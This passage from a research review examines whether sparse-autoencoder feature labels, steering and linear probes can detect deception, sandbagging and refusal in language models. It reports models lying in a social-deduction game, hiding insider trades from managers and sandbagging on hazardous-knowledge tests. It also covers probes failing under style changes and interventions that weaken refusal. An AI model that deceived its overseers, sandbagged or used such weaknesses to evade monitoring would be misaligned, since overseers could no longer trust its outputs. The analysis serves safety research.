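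In other cases, the model told the same lie in different words. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that these features influence how the model expresses deception rather than whether it deceives. Random variation between outputs could also change the wording, so repeated runs with and without steering would be needed to separate the two explanations.

The study also did not compare feature steering with a simpler intervention, such as telling the model to be honest or removing the order to win ruthlessly.

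### Why a lie may not activate a deception feature

The sentence "I am a Snail" doesn't mention deception, and a speaker who had been given the role of Snail could honestly say the same words. It is a lie because the prompt gave the speaker a different role, possibly thousands of words earlier.

Labelling models receive only short excerpts, 32 tokens long in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. A labelling model can easily label a feature "deception" if it fires on excerpts about betrayal and trickery. But when a feature fires on actual lies, the excerpts may contain only ordinary claims, such as a player naming a faction or a trader describing market research, without the earlier context that shows the claims are false. The model would probably label this feature something like "statements of group membership", and a search for "deception" would miss it.

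So searching by label favours features for the topic of deception and misses any features for the act of deceiving. This is an inference from how labelling works, and nobody has tested it on the Secret Agenda transcripts. It explains why the general deception features could have accurate labels and still be useless as lie detectors.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) usefully defines what such a detector should find. A knowing falsehood is a statement the model believes to be false. It is contextual if the transcript contains clear evidence against the statement, and introspective if recognising it requires further knowledge about the model. The snail lie is contextual, because another language model that read the whole transcript could catch it by comparing the assigned role with the speech. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested only SAE features, not this kind of monitor, so their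 paper's subtitle, which calls current safety tools "blind", is too broad.

### Whether any single feature carries lying

DeLeeuw and colleagues also consider the explanation that lying depends on many parts of the model's activity and has no feature of its own. Better labels would not help in that case.

A balanced version of the game shows what a single feature would have to do. Suppose snails and slugs each claim to be snails half of the time and slugs the other half. Then there are four equally common cases:

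| Role | Claim | Lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Snail | "I am a Snail" | no |
| Slug | "I am a Slug" | no |
| Slug | "I am a Snail" | yes |
| Snail | "I am a Slug" | yes |

A feature for the role has an AUROC of 0.5, because half of the lies and half of the honest statements come from slugs. A feature for the claim also gets 0.5, and no weighted sum of the two does better. A single feature or linear probe can detect these lies only if the model has already computed that the role and the claim don't match. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested only features chosen by label, but they could have looked for such a feature by example-based selection, using honest games as well as deceptive ones.

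Work with other data suggests that some features do separate honest from deceptive conditions. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) selected the SAE features whose activations differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. The strongest features at layer 16 were active almost only under truthful instructions, and the strongest at layer 32 almost only under deceptive ones. However, because the instructions themselves differ, such features might detect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie.

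Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained some probes on all the features of a Gemma Scope dictionary and others on the original activations of Gemma 2 27B. Both kinds did about equally well, so the dictionary seems to keep most of what a probe can use. This doesn't show that any one feature is enough, because a probe can combine thousands of them.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, argues more directly against the idea that a single direction captures deception. On Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, a probe that used one principal component of the activations had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while one that used five had 0.91 to 0.99. But the first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most, which need not be the direction that best separates lies from honest answers. Kumar's ordinary linear probe,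 which also uses a single direction, scored at least 0.998 on the same kind of data.

Kumar's transfer tests are better evidence. A probe trained on instructed false answers often did badly on MASK, a benchmark in which models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, with an AUROC between 0.15 and 0.75 depending on the model. Retraining the probe at the layer that suited the target data did not improve results overall. This suggests that different kinds of lie correspond to different directions, each of which may still be simple. An analyst looking for "the deception feature" may need several features, and each could be labelled as something other than deception.

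### Insider trading and unlabelled features

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues chose features without using their labels. They combined passages from the prompts of Scheurer and colleagues into 149 insider-trading prompts and gave these to a compressed version of Llama 70B. They used a set of rules to classify each response as "engagement" if the model executed a trade, "helpful" if it found a trade without executing it, and "refusal" otherwise, which was the category for most responses.

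They then recorded SAE activations with a dictionary for an 8B Llama model and another for a 70B one, each with about 65,000 features. For every feature, they computed

$$\left|\,\overline{f}_{\text{engagement}} - \overline{f}_{\text{refusal}}\,\right|$$

where each term is the feature's mean activation in that group, and ranked the features by this difference. They also plotted all the examples with t-SNE, a method that places similar examples close together on a two-dimensional map. The engagement and refusal examples formed visibly separate groups with both dictionaries. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that unlabelled activations can help to assess risk even where labelled features fail.

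The researchers looked up the labels of the 8B features after the ranking. The four they list are about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, and none is about honesty. A response that executes a trade naturally contains an order with a quantity, while a refusal may contain neither, so the separation could come from the topic and format of the text. DeLeeuw and colleagues interpret the same features as signs of ethical decision-making, but legal trades would probably activate them too.

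Making an insider trade is also different from lying about it. In the original experiment, GPT-4 deceived its managers afterwards, by hiding its reasons for the trade. The new classification covers only the trade, so it can't show that the activations separate honest responses from deceptive ones.

The plots are weak evidence even for a general difference between the groups. With tens of thousands of features and 149 prompts, some features will differ by chance, and a heatmap of the largest differences will always show a contrast. The researchers didn't test the selected features on new prompts or compare them with a word count. A better comparison would use legal and illegal trades in the same format, followed by true and false reports about them.

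### Similar problems with coffee

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found problems with labels even for a concept as concrete as coffee. They studied Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries, which have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

More than 150 features had "coffee" in their labels, five of them at layer 18. Those five labels covered coffee in general, coffee-related experiences, cafés, coffee's cultural significance, and drinks such as wine and coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label and compared the features' rescaled activations. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists, when guessing would give one, so an analyst could hardly use the labels to choose between the five features.

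The drinks feature did not fire on the word "coffee" by itself but did fire on "cup of poison". Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently. The one at layer 29 fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". Its effect therefore matched its activations, and only the label was wrong.

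Some features behaved as their labels suggested. A general coffee feature at layer 18 fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Features for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also worked well.

Steering was sensitive to strength. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 but tea at strength 6, and the grammar began to deteriorate at 8. The paper shows one short output for each setting, so the change from baseball to soccer may just be a random effect of a small disturbance. Ronge and colleagues also chose their examples by hand and don't estimate how common such failures are.

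These results make the deception experiments harder to interpret, because DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly tested one feature at a time at the ends of the strength scale and may have missed useful effects at moderate strengths. Their negative results are good evidence against relying on the labels, but weaker evidence that the features don't influence lying.

### Probes trained on honest and deceptive examples

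A supervised probe learns a direction from examples of honesty and deception, so it doesn't need feature labels. The standard reference is *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method and test its limits in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

Each training example is an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement. The statement has the same wording in both cases. A logistic regression is trained to predict the instruction from the activations. The last five tokens are excluded so that the prediction can't depend on whether the finished statement is true.

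Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe worked well on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately failing safety tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives its AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. The probe used Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that kept lying when DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed its deception features. Nobody has tried the probe on Secret Agenda, but its results suggest that the model's activations contain information about deception.

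The probe also sometimes flags honest answers, fiction and role-play as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues give an example in which a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX, and the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may respond to a departure from the assigned role.

Kumar's results give another reason to doubt that such probes detect lies. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite an instruction to lie. The probe scored these almost exactly as highly as real lies. It apparently detected the instruction to deceive, or an intention to follow it, whether or not the answer was false. In Secret Agenda, such a probe might flag an honest confession just because the prompt encourages deception.

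How well a probe detects deception depends heavily on the kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. Its mean AUROC was 0.689, but scores ranged from 0.374, on lies told under pressure, to 0.984, on a game in which the model has to convince a user of something false. They then trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery. Choosing the best one for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because they chose each probe on the same data they used to score it, although the same probes often did best on new data too.

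Natarajan and colleagues trained probes directly on each of the ten datasets, and the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of them. Moustafa and colleagues found a similar gap on Mistral Small 3.1. A probe trained and tested on one dataset can also use that dataset's style or topic, so these high scores don't prove that the probes detect deception itself. Kumar found that changes of style, such as writing like a pirate, could reduce a probe's performance on the largest Gemma 3 model to chance. Training on four styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98 on four other styles.

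| Probes | Models | Strong results (AUROC) | Weak results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96–0.999 on strategic deception | false alarms on fiction and role-play |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, with training on each | standard probe: 0.374 on lies under pressure |
| Kumar | Gemma 3, 1B–27B | at least 0.998 on instructed false answers | as low as 0.15 on another kind of lie |
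| Moustafa and colleagues | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.93 on average, with training on each dataset | logistic probe: 0.47 on average across lie types |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | large open models, including Qwen3.5-397B | 0.987 on hidden side tasks | does not target misleading but true statements |

A probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 still picks up the relevant information, but it tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* studied this problem in models that learned to deceive because training rewarded it. Truth probes fitted only on compliant answers scored near zero at the final layer, while probes fitted on both compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The first probes lacked suitable training data, and someone who tested only them might have concluded that the models no longer represented the truth.

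Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to solve the problem with more varied examples. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They also used more complex probes that combine several layers and tokens. To score a response, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer, and took the difference between the two probe scores, which cancels much of the effect of the context.

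In SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent may secretly carry out a second task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference is small, but the probe takes far less compute to run. In another test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the transcripts had the same structure. An earlier study had found probes ineffective on hidden goals. Most of the lies used to train the probe contradicted something in the transcript, so the hidden-goal test is a demanding check of whether the probe transfers to other lies.

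The result is stronger than anything DeLeeuw and colleagues report for a labelled feature, but it required a large set of honest and deceptive examples. FIBS is also mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of its transcripts include reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues target false statements, so their method may miss a model that misleads without saying anything false. This could be a serious gap in games where players can evade questions. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between language models and found that the models deceived mainly by evasion and told few outright lies.

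## Deception-labelled features and claims of consciousness

In Secret Agenda, researchers could compare deception labels with a known lie, but nobody knows whether a model is telling the truth when it denies being conscious. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, relied on feature labels to interpret such denials. When they suppressed deception-labelled features in Llama 3.3 70B, the model nearly always said it was conscious, and when they amplified the features, it usually said it was not. The effect is large, but it is evidence about the model's honesty only if the features do what their labels suggest.

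Berg and colleagues, at the company AE Studio, ask when models claim to have subjective experience, and whether such claims are just roleplay. They don't claim that any current model is conscious.

### The prompt and the six features

The experiment starts with a prompt that tells the model to "focus on any focus itself", feed its output back into its input and avoid abstract, third-person explanations. Berg and colleagues call this self-referential processing. They chose it because several theories of consciousness treat feedback or self-monitoring as central, though they concede that a prompt doesn't add feedback to the network itself.

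They first tried the prompt on seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models, with 50 trials each. After the prompt, they asked the model what "the direct subjective experience" was, if any. The models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. The controls were a prompt to write Roman history, a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness, and no introductory prompt. Under these conditions, six of the models reported an experience in at most 2% of trials, but Claude 4 Opus did so in every trial without an introductory prompt.

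For steering, Berg and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and features from Goodfire, the company whose dashboard DeLeeuw and colleagues also used. After the self-referential prompt, they asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told the model to answer honestly and directly. They steered with six features at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten runs at each setting. On a project page, Berg and colleagues give the share of runs in which the model said yes:

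| Feature label | −0.6 | No steering | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 30% | 10% |
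| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 30% | 0% |

They also steered with two to four of these features at once, drawn at random for each trial. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials that suppressed the features and 16% of the 50 that amplified them.

Under suppression, the rates were near the ceiling for the two features with "roleplay" or "roleplaying" in their labels, but "Acts of deception and dishonesty" reached only 60%. The paper describes the rates as near the ceiling for every feature. With ten runs per setting, a rise from 30% to 60% could easily be chance. The results for that feature across the full range of strengths are better evidence of a real effect. The model's answer was yes in 27 of 40 runs at strengths from −0.6 to −0.3, and in 8 of 40 from +0.3 to +0.6.

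### The argument that the denials are the performance

Berg and colleagues found that amplifying features for deception or roleplay produced fewer claims of consciousness, and suppressing those features produced more. A common explanation for such claims is that the model guesses what the user wants and plays along, but Berg and colleagues argue that amplification should then have produced more of them. They conclude that, at face value, the models may be roleplaying their denials of consciousness instead.

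This requires the features to relate to honesty in general. Berg and colleagues tested that by steering with them on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model judged 44% of the answers truthful under suppression and 20% under amplification. Answers were more truthful under suppression in 28 of the 29 question categories they could compare.

They also considered the possibility that suppression simply weakens the training that teaches models to deny consciousness. They give three reasons for doubting this:

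- When they repeated the steering after the three control prompts, with 20 trials each, the model never claimed an experience.
- Suppression did not make the model produce violent, toxic, sexual, political or self-harm content that training normally discourages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were between 1.00 and 1.35.
- In the earlier test on closed models, the prompt to generate ideas about consciousness led to almost no claims, so the topic alone does not seem to be enough.

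Berg and colleagues also report that GPT, Claude and Gemini models described their state in similar adjectives after the self-referential prompt, although different companies trained them. But the typical adjectives included "focused", "present" and "recursive", which are close to the wording of the prompt.

They also warn that if the same features support truthful statements about the world and about the model itself, training a model to deny experience could teach it to conceal its internal states. This warning, too, depends on the labels being right.

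### How well the checks support the labels

The control prompts pose a problem for the argument. Berg and colleagues cite the nearly identical disclaimers that models gave after these prompts as a sign that the denials are scripted. Yet Llama kept denying experience after the same prompts when its deception features were suppressed. If suppression makes the model honest, those denials were honest. Its denials here and its claims of experience elsewhere could both be true if it has experiences only during self-referential processing, but then the disclaimers are not evidence that the denials are scripted.

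The lack of any effect after the control prompts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the effect of steering can depend on how close the model already is to saying yes. *Introspection or entropy?* repeated an Anthropic experiment on 14 open models, adding concept vectors to their activations and asking them yes-or-no questions. It attributed the shifts in their answers to how confident the models were in yes or no before the intervention.

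A rough calculation shows how this could apply here. Going from 30% to 96% is a change in log-odds of

$$\log\frac{0.96}{0.04} - \log\frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 4.0$$

Suppose the model would say yes in only 0.1% of unsteered runs after a control prompt. The same change would raise this to about 5%, and 20 trials would still have a one in three chance of producing no claims. So the features could push equally hard towards "yes" after either prompt, but have a visible effect only after the self-referential one.

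The test with disallowed content is good evidence that suppression does not disable safety training as a whole. But the project page's claim that steering had no effect on toxic or violent content is too strong, because the average toxicity rating was 1.00 under suppression and 2.05 under amplification. A model can also learn to deny consciousness separately from learning to refuse abusive requests, so one behavior could weaken without the other.

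The TruthfulQA result lacks a score for the unsteered model. If that score was also 44%, suppression had no effect and amplification made the model less accurate. If it was higher, both interventions reduced accuracy. The consciousness question has a baseline of 30%, and most of the change comes from suppression. The two effects may therefore be less alike than they appear from the pairs of numbers.

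A model can answer a TruthfulQA question wrongly without lying, because it may have learned a misconception as fact. The judge had to label each answer "truthful" or "deceptive", without a reference answer. These scores could therefore reflect a change in accuracy without any change in honesty.

### The missing random features

Berg and colleagues say that they "identified a set" of deception and roleplay features but don't explain how, so it is unclear how many candidates they considered or whether they chose these six before or after seeing the effects of steering. They also report no test with random features, so we can't tell how unusual the effect is among the thousands of features in the dictionary.

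Such a test would be simple. The researchers could draw $N$ random sets of two to four features, steer with each at the same strengths, and compute the difference $D_r$ between the share of yes answers under suppression and under amplification. For the deception features, the difference is $D = 0.96 - 0.16 = 0.80$. The probability of a difference at least this large, if the deception features were no different from random ones, would be estimated by

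$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : D_r \ge D\}}{N+1}$$

If none of 99 random sets reached 0.80, $p$ would be 0.01. Many random features may hardly affect the output, so it would also help to include features known to steer strongly but with unrelated labels. Features for directness, formality or being an AI would be especially useful, since each is a different possible explanation for the same answers.

A random control can confirm that an effect is specific to the chosen features, but not what the effect means. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, the researchers removed 200 selected features at once, and the effect was four to eight standard deviations away from that of removing random sets of the same size. In earlier work with larger sets, the apparent result had disappeared when compared with the effect of random features. However, the effect of the selected features was to induce hallucinations,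 and the model did not become better calibrated.

The choice of random features for comparison also matters. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) chose 112 features without using labels, because steering with them changed whether a model revealed a secret key. It compared the ten features that occurred most often in its prompts with 100 groups of ten random features "from the feature dictionary", a term it also uses for its list of 112. If the random groups came from that list, the test compared deception features with other deception features.

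Berg and colleagues also did not compare the features with a simpler method, such as a difference-in-means direction computed from honest and dishonest answers. Their question asks for an honest answer, which is a basic form of prompting. Without steering, the model said yes to it in only three of ten runs. Suppressing deception features mostly led to the opposite answer, and the features' labels are the only reason to trust that answer more.

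### Other explanations of the same effect

The model's answers under amplification suggest that the features may control a topic. In one, the model wrote, "My words are a fabrication of awareness." In another, it called itself a machine designed to maintain "the illusion of awareness". If a feature represents the topic of pretence, amplifying it should make the model write about pretence. The easiest way to fit pretence into an answer about consciousness is to say that the awareness is fake, which counts as a denial. The model could give this answer without becoming less honest.

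Suppression might instead weaken the model's representation of itself as an AI. Of the two features that reached 100%, one has a label about concealing an artificial nature and the other about the assistant playing a character. Both probably fire on text where it matters that the speaker is an AI. Subtracting them could make the model answer as a person would, and nearly everyone says yes when asked whether they are conscious. Nobody has tested this, but an easy test would be to ask the steered model whether it is human or had breakfast. If it also said yes to those questions, we could learn little about its honesty from its claims of consciousness.

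The effect may also come from trained denials. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced statements about consciousness through the training of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Standard denials were almost absent from the text used for initial training, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used afterwards. Training on those dialogues made the models speak as AIs by default. A later stage, which trained them on preferred and rejected answers, suppressed the remaining claims of consciousness.

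Šekrst's models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the details may not apply to Llama 3.3 70B. If they do, suppressing the features could weaken a habit of denying consciousness, learned late in training, and bring back an earlier habit of affirming it, learned from text that people wrote about themselves. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. On this view, Berg and colleagues may be right that training produced the denials, but that doesn't make the affirmations more credible.

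Denials also depend on the conversation. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured denials in 115 models and found that the best predictor of whether a model later denied experience was whether it had denied having preferences in its first answer. Models were less likely to deny experience if they had chosen a creative task about consciousness in between. The self-referential prompt could have a similar effect, especially as it forbids the abstract explanations that a standard disclaimer usually contains.

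Berg and colleagues acknowledge a possibility that weakens their main argument. A model might imitate human descriptions of experience without internally representing this as roleplay. Its claims would then be simulated without involving deception or roleplay features, so there would be no reason to expect amplifying those features to increase such claims.

### The label shared with Secret Agenda

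DeLeeuw and colleagues also tested a feature labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". Like Berg and colleagues, they used Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's features, so it is very probably the same feature. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, the model lied with the feature set to either extreme. In Berg and colleagues' experiment, the model answered yes 70% of the time with the feature at −0.6 and 10% of the time at +0.6.

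These results count against using the feature as a general switch for honesty. Suppressing it did not make the model admit its role in the game, where the truth was known, so the change in its answer about consciousness can't be taken as a change from lying to honesty.

The feature may still have some influence on honesty. The game's prompt told the model to win ruthlessly, so the model may have been almost certain to lie. As with the control prompts, steering could then have made lying less likely without changing the outcome in a handful of runs. The methods may also differ, because Berg and colleagues subtracted the feature's direction even where the feature was inactive, while Goodfire's dashboard may only have set the feature to zero.

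The feature might also affect how the model talks about itself or about deception, without affecting whether it lies. To separate these possibilities, one would have to run both tasks with the same steering method and strengths and record whether the feature is active before the model answers.

### Labelled features and sandbagging

An informal experiment from December 2025 used labelled features to study sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, in a setting where the correct answers are known. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50, in which they had found a feature labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". They tested whether features related to deception or to awareness of being tested would restore the model's performance better than random features.

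They gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It answered 58.6% correctly with a normal prompt and 15.6% with a prompt that told it to sandbag. They then chose 15 features by hand, steered with each at strengths of ±0.5 and ±1.0, and computed how much of the lost accuracy came back:

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{steered}} - 0.156}{0.586 - 0.156}$$

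Some features related to sandbagging or testing did better than unrelated ones, and about as well as features for expertise or truthfulness. But amplifying a feature for Japanese emoticons also restored some of the accuracy, and the researchers could not explain why. Features about giving the best possible performance and about accuracy had no significant effect at any strength, although their labels made them obvious candidates. The researchers called the results ambiguous.

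Part of the recovery could come from disrupting the model. WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing gives about 25%. A model that sandbags at 15.6% is avoiding correct answers, and any disruption that made it guess at random would give $R = (0.25 - 0.156)/0.43$, or about 22%. Earlier studies restored hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model's weights or activations, apparently with more success than feature steering had here. The experiment tested unrelated features but no random directions of the same size, so it can't separate the effect of a label's concept from the effect of disrupting the model in general.

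Prompting also worked, without any access to the model's activations. The researchers added a sentence telling the model that it was now deployed and no longer being tested. They don't expect this to work on a model that sandbags competently, since such a model might take the sentence as a sign of a test. But their own sandbagging model was only following a prompt, so the features that worked on it may not work on a competent sandbagger either.

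### Testing the denials without feature labels

Researchers can use truth classifiers to study models' denials of consciousness without feature labels. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, trained such classifiers on questions with known answers and applied them to questions about sentience. They used Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. One of their three methods projects activations onto a difference-in-means direction between questions whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no.

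The main difficulty is that a classifier might just predict the model's upcoming answer. Kaiser and Enderby therefore included questions on which the model's answer and its knowledge should differ. For example, they asked models whether they had knowledge about assembling firearms, which training may have taught them to deny. They also used system prompts that told the model to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No".

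The models consistently attributed consciousness to humans and denied it for themselves. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful. The models' answers therefore seem to match what they represent as true, but this doesn't show that they lack experience. Training could have changed that representation along with the answer. Nobody can check the classifiers on sentience itself either, because there are no questions about a model's sentience with known answers.

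The study also doesn't directly contradict Berg and colleagues, because Kaiser and Enderby asked their questions without the self-referential prompt. Berg and colleagues' Llama also denied experience in ordinary contexts, even with its deception features suppressed. Kaiser and Enderby say the two approaches address different questions and suggest combining them. One could run a truth classifier after the self-referential prompt, with and without steering, and check whether the classifier's output changes along with the model's answer. If only the answer changed, suppression would be making the model say something it does not represent as true.

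No independent group appears to have repeated the steering experiment. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface, which makes an exact repeat harder. Neuronpedia hosts Goodfire's layer-50 dictionary for the model, but at least some of the labels there come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The text of Berg and colleagues' paper identifies the six features only by their labels, so someone who searches Neuronpedia for the same words may steer with different features.

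## Refusal features found by label and by example

Nobody can check whether a model is right to deny being conscious, but anyone can see whether it has refused a request. This makes refusal a useful test of how to choose features. It is also a concept for which one short label can cover three different things. A feature labelled "refusal" might fire on texts about refusing, on harmful requests, or when the model itself is about to refuse. Four examples separate them:

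| Text | About refusing | Harmful request | Model about to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news report about a witness who refuses to testify | yes | no | no |
| A request for bomb-making instructions, which the model declines | no | yes | yes |
| The same request inside a jailbreak, which the model answers | no | yes | no |
| "How can I kill a Python process?", which the model declines | no | no | yes |

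The main studies of refusal features chose them by example, by effect or by both, and used labels only afterwards, if at all. They are therefore indirect evidence about label search, showing which features matter for refusal and sometimes which labels those features have.

### A feature found in a single refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They did not rely on labels, because earlier work at Anthropic had found that labels can fail to predict the effects of steering.

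Instead, they asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. Of the 24,576 features in their dictionary for the sixth layer, fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped candidate features to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and safe prompts, many of them disguised. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect.

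The second step was necessary because Feature 216, for example, was also active in the Molotov refusal but made the model talk about Western philosophy.

O'Brien and colleagues compared feature steering to a system prompt that told the model to consider safety, and to attention steering, which makes parts of the model attend more to that prompt. The refusal rates are for WildGuard. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

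| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Difference (points) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33% | 6.03% | 52.30 | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 51.40 | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Attention steering | 91.60% | 56.40% | 35.20 | 56.30% | 69.10% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 50.02 | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 27.66 | 35.98% | 35.56% |

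The feature clearly controls refusal, and a single prompt about one kind of weapon was enough to find it. But steering with the feature did not help the model tell harmful prompts from safe ones. At a strength of 10, refusals rose by 32 percentage points on harmful prompts and 35 on safe ones. At 12, the model refused most safe prompts too.

The WildGuard gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used WildGuard to choose the feature and its strength. They also ran a separate test, Crescendo, in which an attacker leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. The average success rate of these attacks fell from 56% to 43% at a strength of 10 and to 33% at 12. The system prompt reduced it to 29%, with almost no loss on the general benchmarks.

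The loss of knowledge and reasoning is harder to explain than the extra refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing a benchmark question. It gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Steering with the philosophy feature could cause even larger losses, so the damage probably comes from steering at high strength and has little to do with safety.

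Steering the feature in Llama 3.1 8B led to a similar trade-off. It raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80% but lowered the MMLU score from 68% to 59%. The study did not compare the feature with a difference-in-means direction, although one for refusal had appeared a few months earlier.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations on the tokens that the chat format adds between the user's instruction and the model's reply. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones to get a candidate direction (160 candidates for a model with 32 layers and five positions). They chose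 one candidate by its effect on refusal in another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and checked that it changed the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They used examples to create the candidates and effects to choose between them, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with features.

Adding the chosen direction at its own layer made the models refuse harmless requests that they normally answer. Asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Interventions on a model's internals can also weaken refusal.

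The name "refusal direction" is itself a label, and it may be too narrow. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, and chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful ones and few of the harmless ones. Their examples cover only one of the cases in the first table, plus ordinary questions with ordinary answers, so we can't use them to tell "this request is harmful" apart from "I am about to refuse". The yoga reply would fit a direction for harmfulness, since the model claimed that a harmless activity was dangerous, but it would also fit a direction for refusal, since a model that has started to refuse needs to give some reason.

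Later work separated harmfulness from refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a different refusal direction at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, a model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse. In those cases, a feature for harmful requests would fire without a refusal, so an analyst has to decide whether to look for a harmfulness feature or a refusal feature before judging any search result.

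### Refusal features and the labels they receive

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the difference-in-means direction to search the dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten features whose decoder directions were closest to the difference-in-means direction. They then estimated how much each feature affected the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effects. Choosing features by estimated effect alone often gave irrelevant ones, because the first word doesn't represent a whole refusal well.

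When the search was repeated for seven kinds of harmful request, seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the results for every kind. These shared features had the most influence on refusal. Other features appeared for only some kinds, and seemed to represent harmful subjects such as violence or drugs. Intervening on these subject features also changed the activity of the shared ones, which suggests that the models first detect harm and then begin to form a refusal.

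Yeo and colleagues sorted the features by cause and effect because they thought the labels might be unfaithful. They describe the shared features as related to ideas such as "compliance" and "approval". An analyst who searched for "refusal" could easily miss features labeled this way.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked at refusals for other reasons too, such as missing information or a request for something a language model can't do. They divided their prompts into 11 categories. For each category, they ranked features by

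$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{harmful, refused}) - f_j(\text{benign, answered})$$

where $f_j$ is the share of prompts on which feature $j$ fires at the token just before the reply. ("Harmful" here includes every prompt that the model ought to decline.) They kept the top ten features and steered with the average of their decoder directions. So examples alone selected the features, and a steering test only helped to decide how many to keep.

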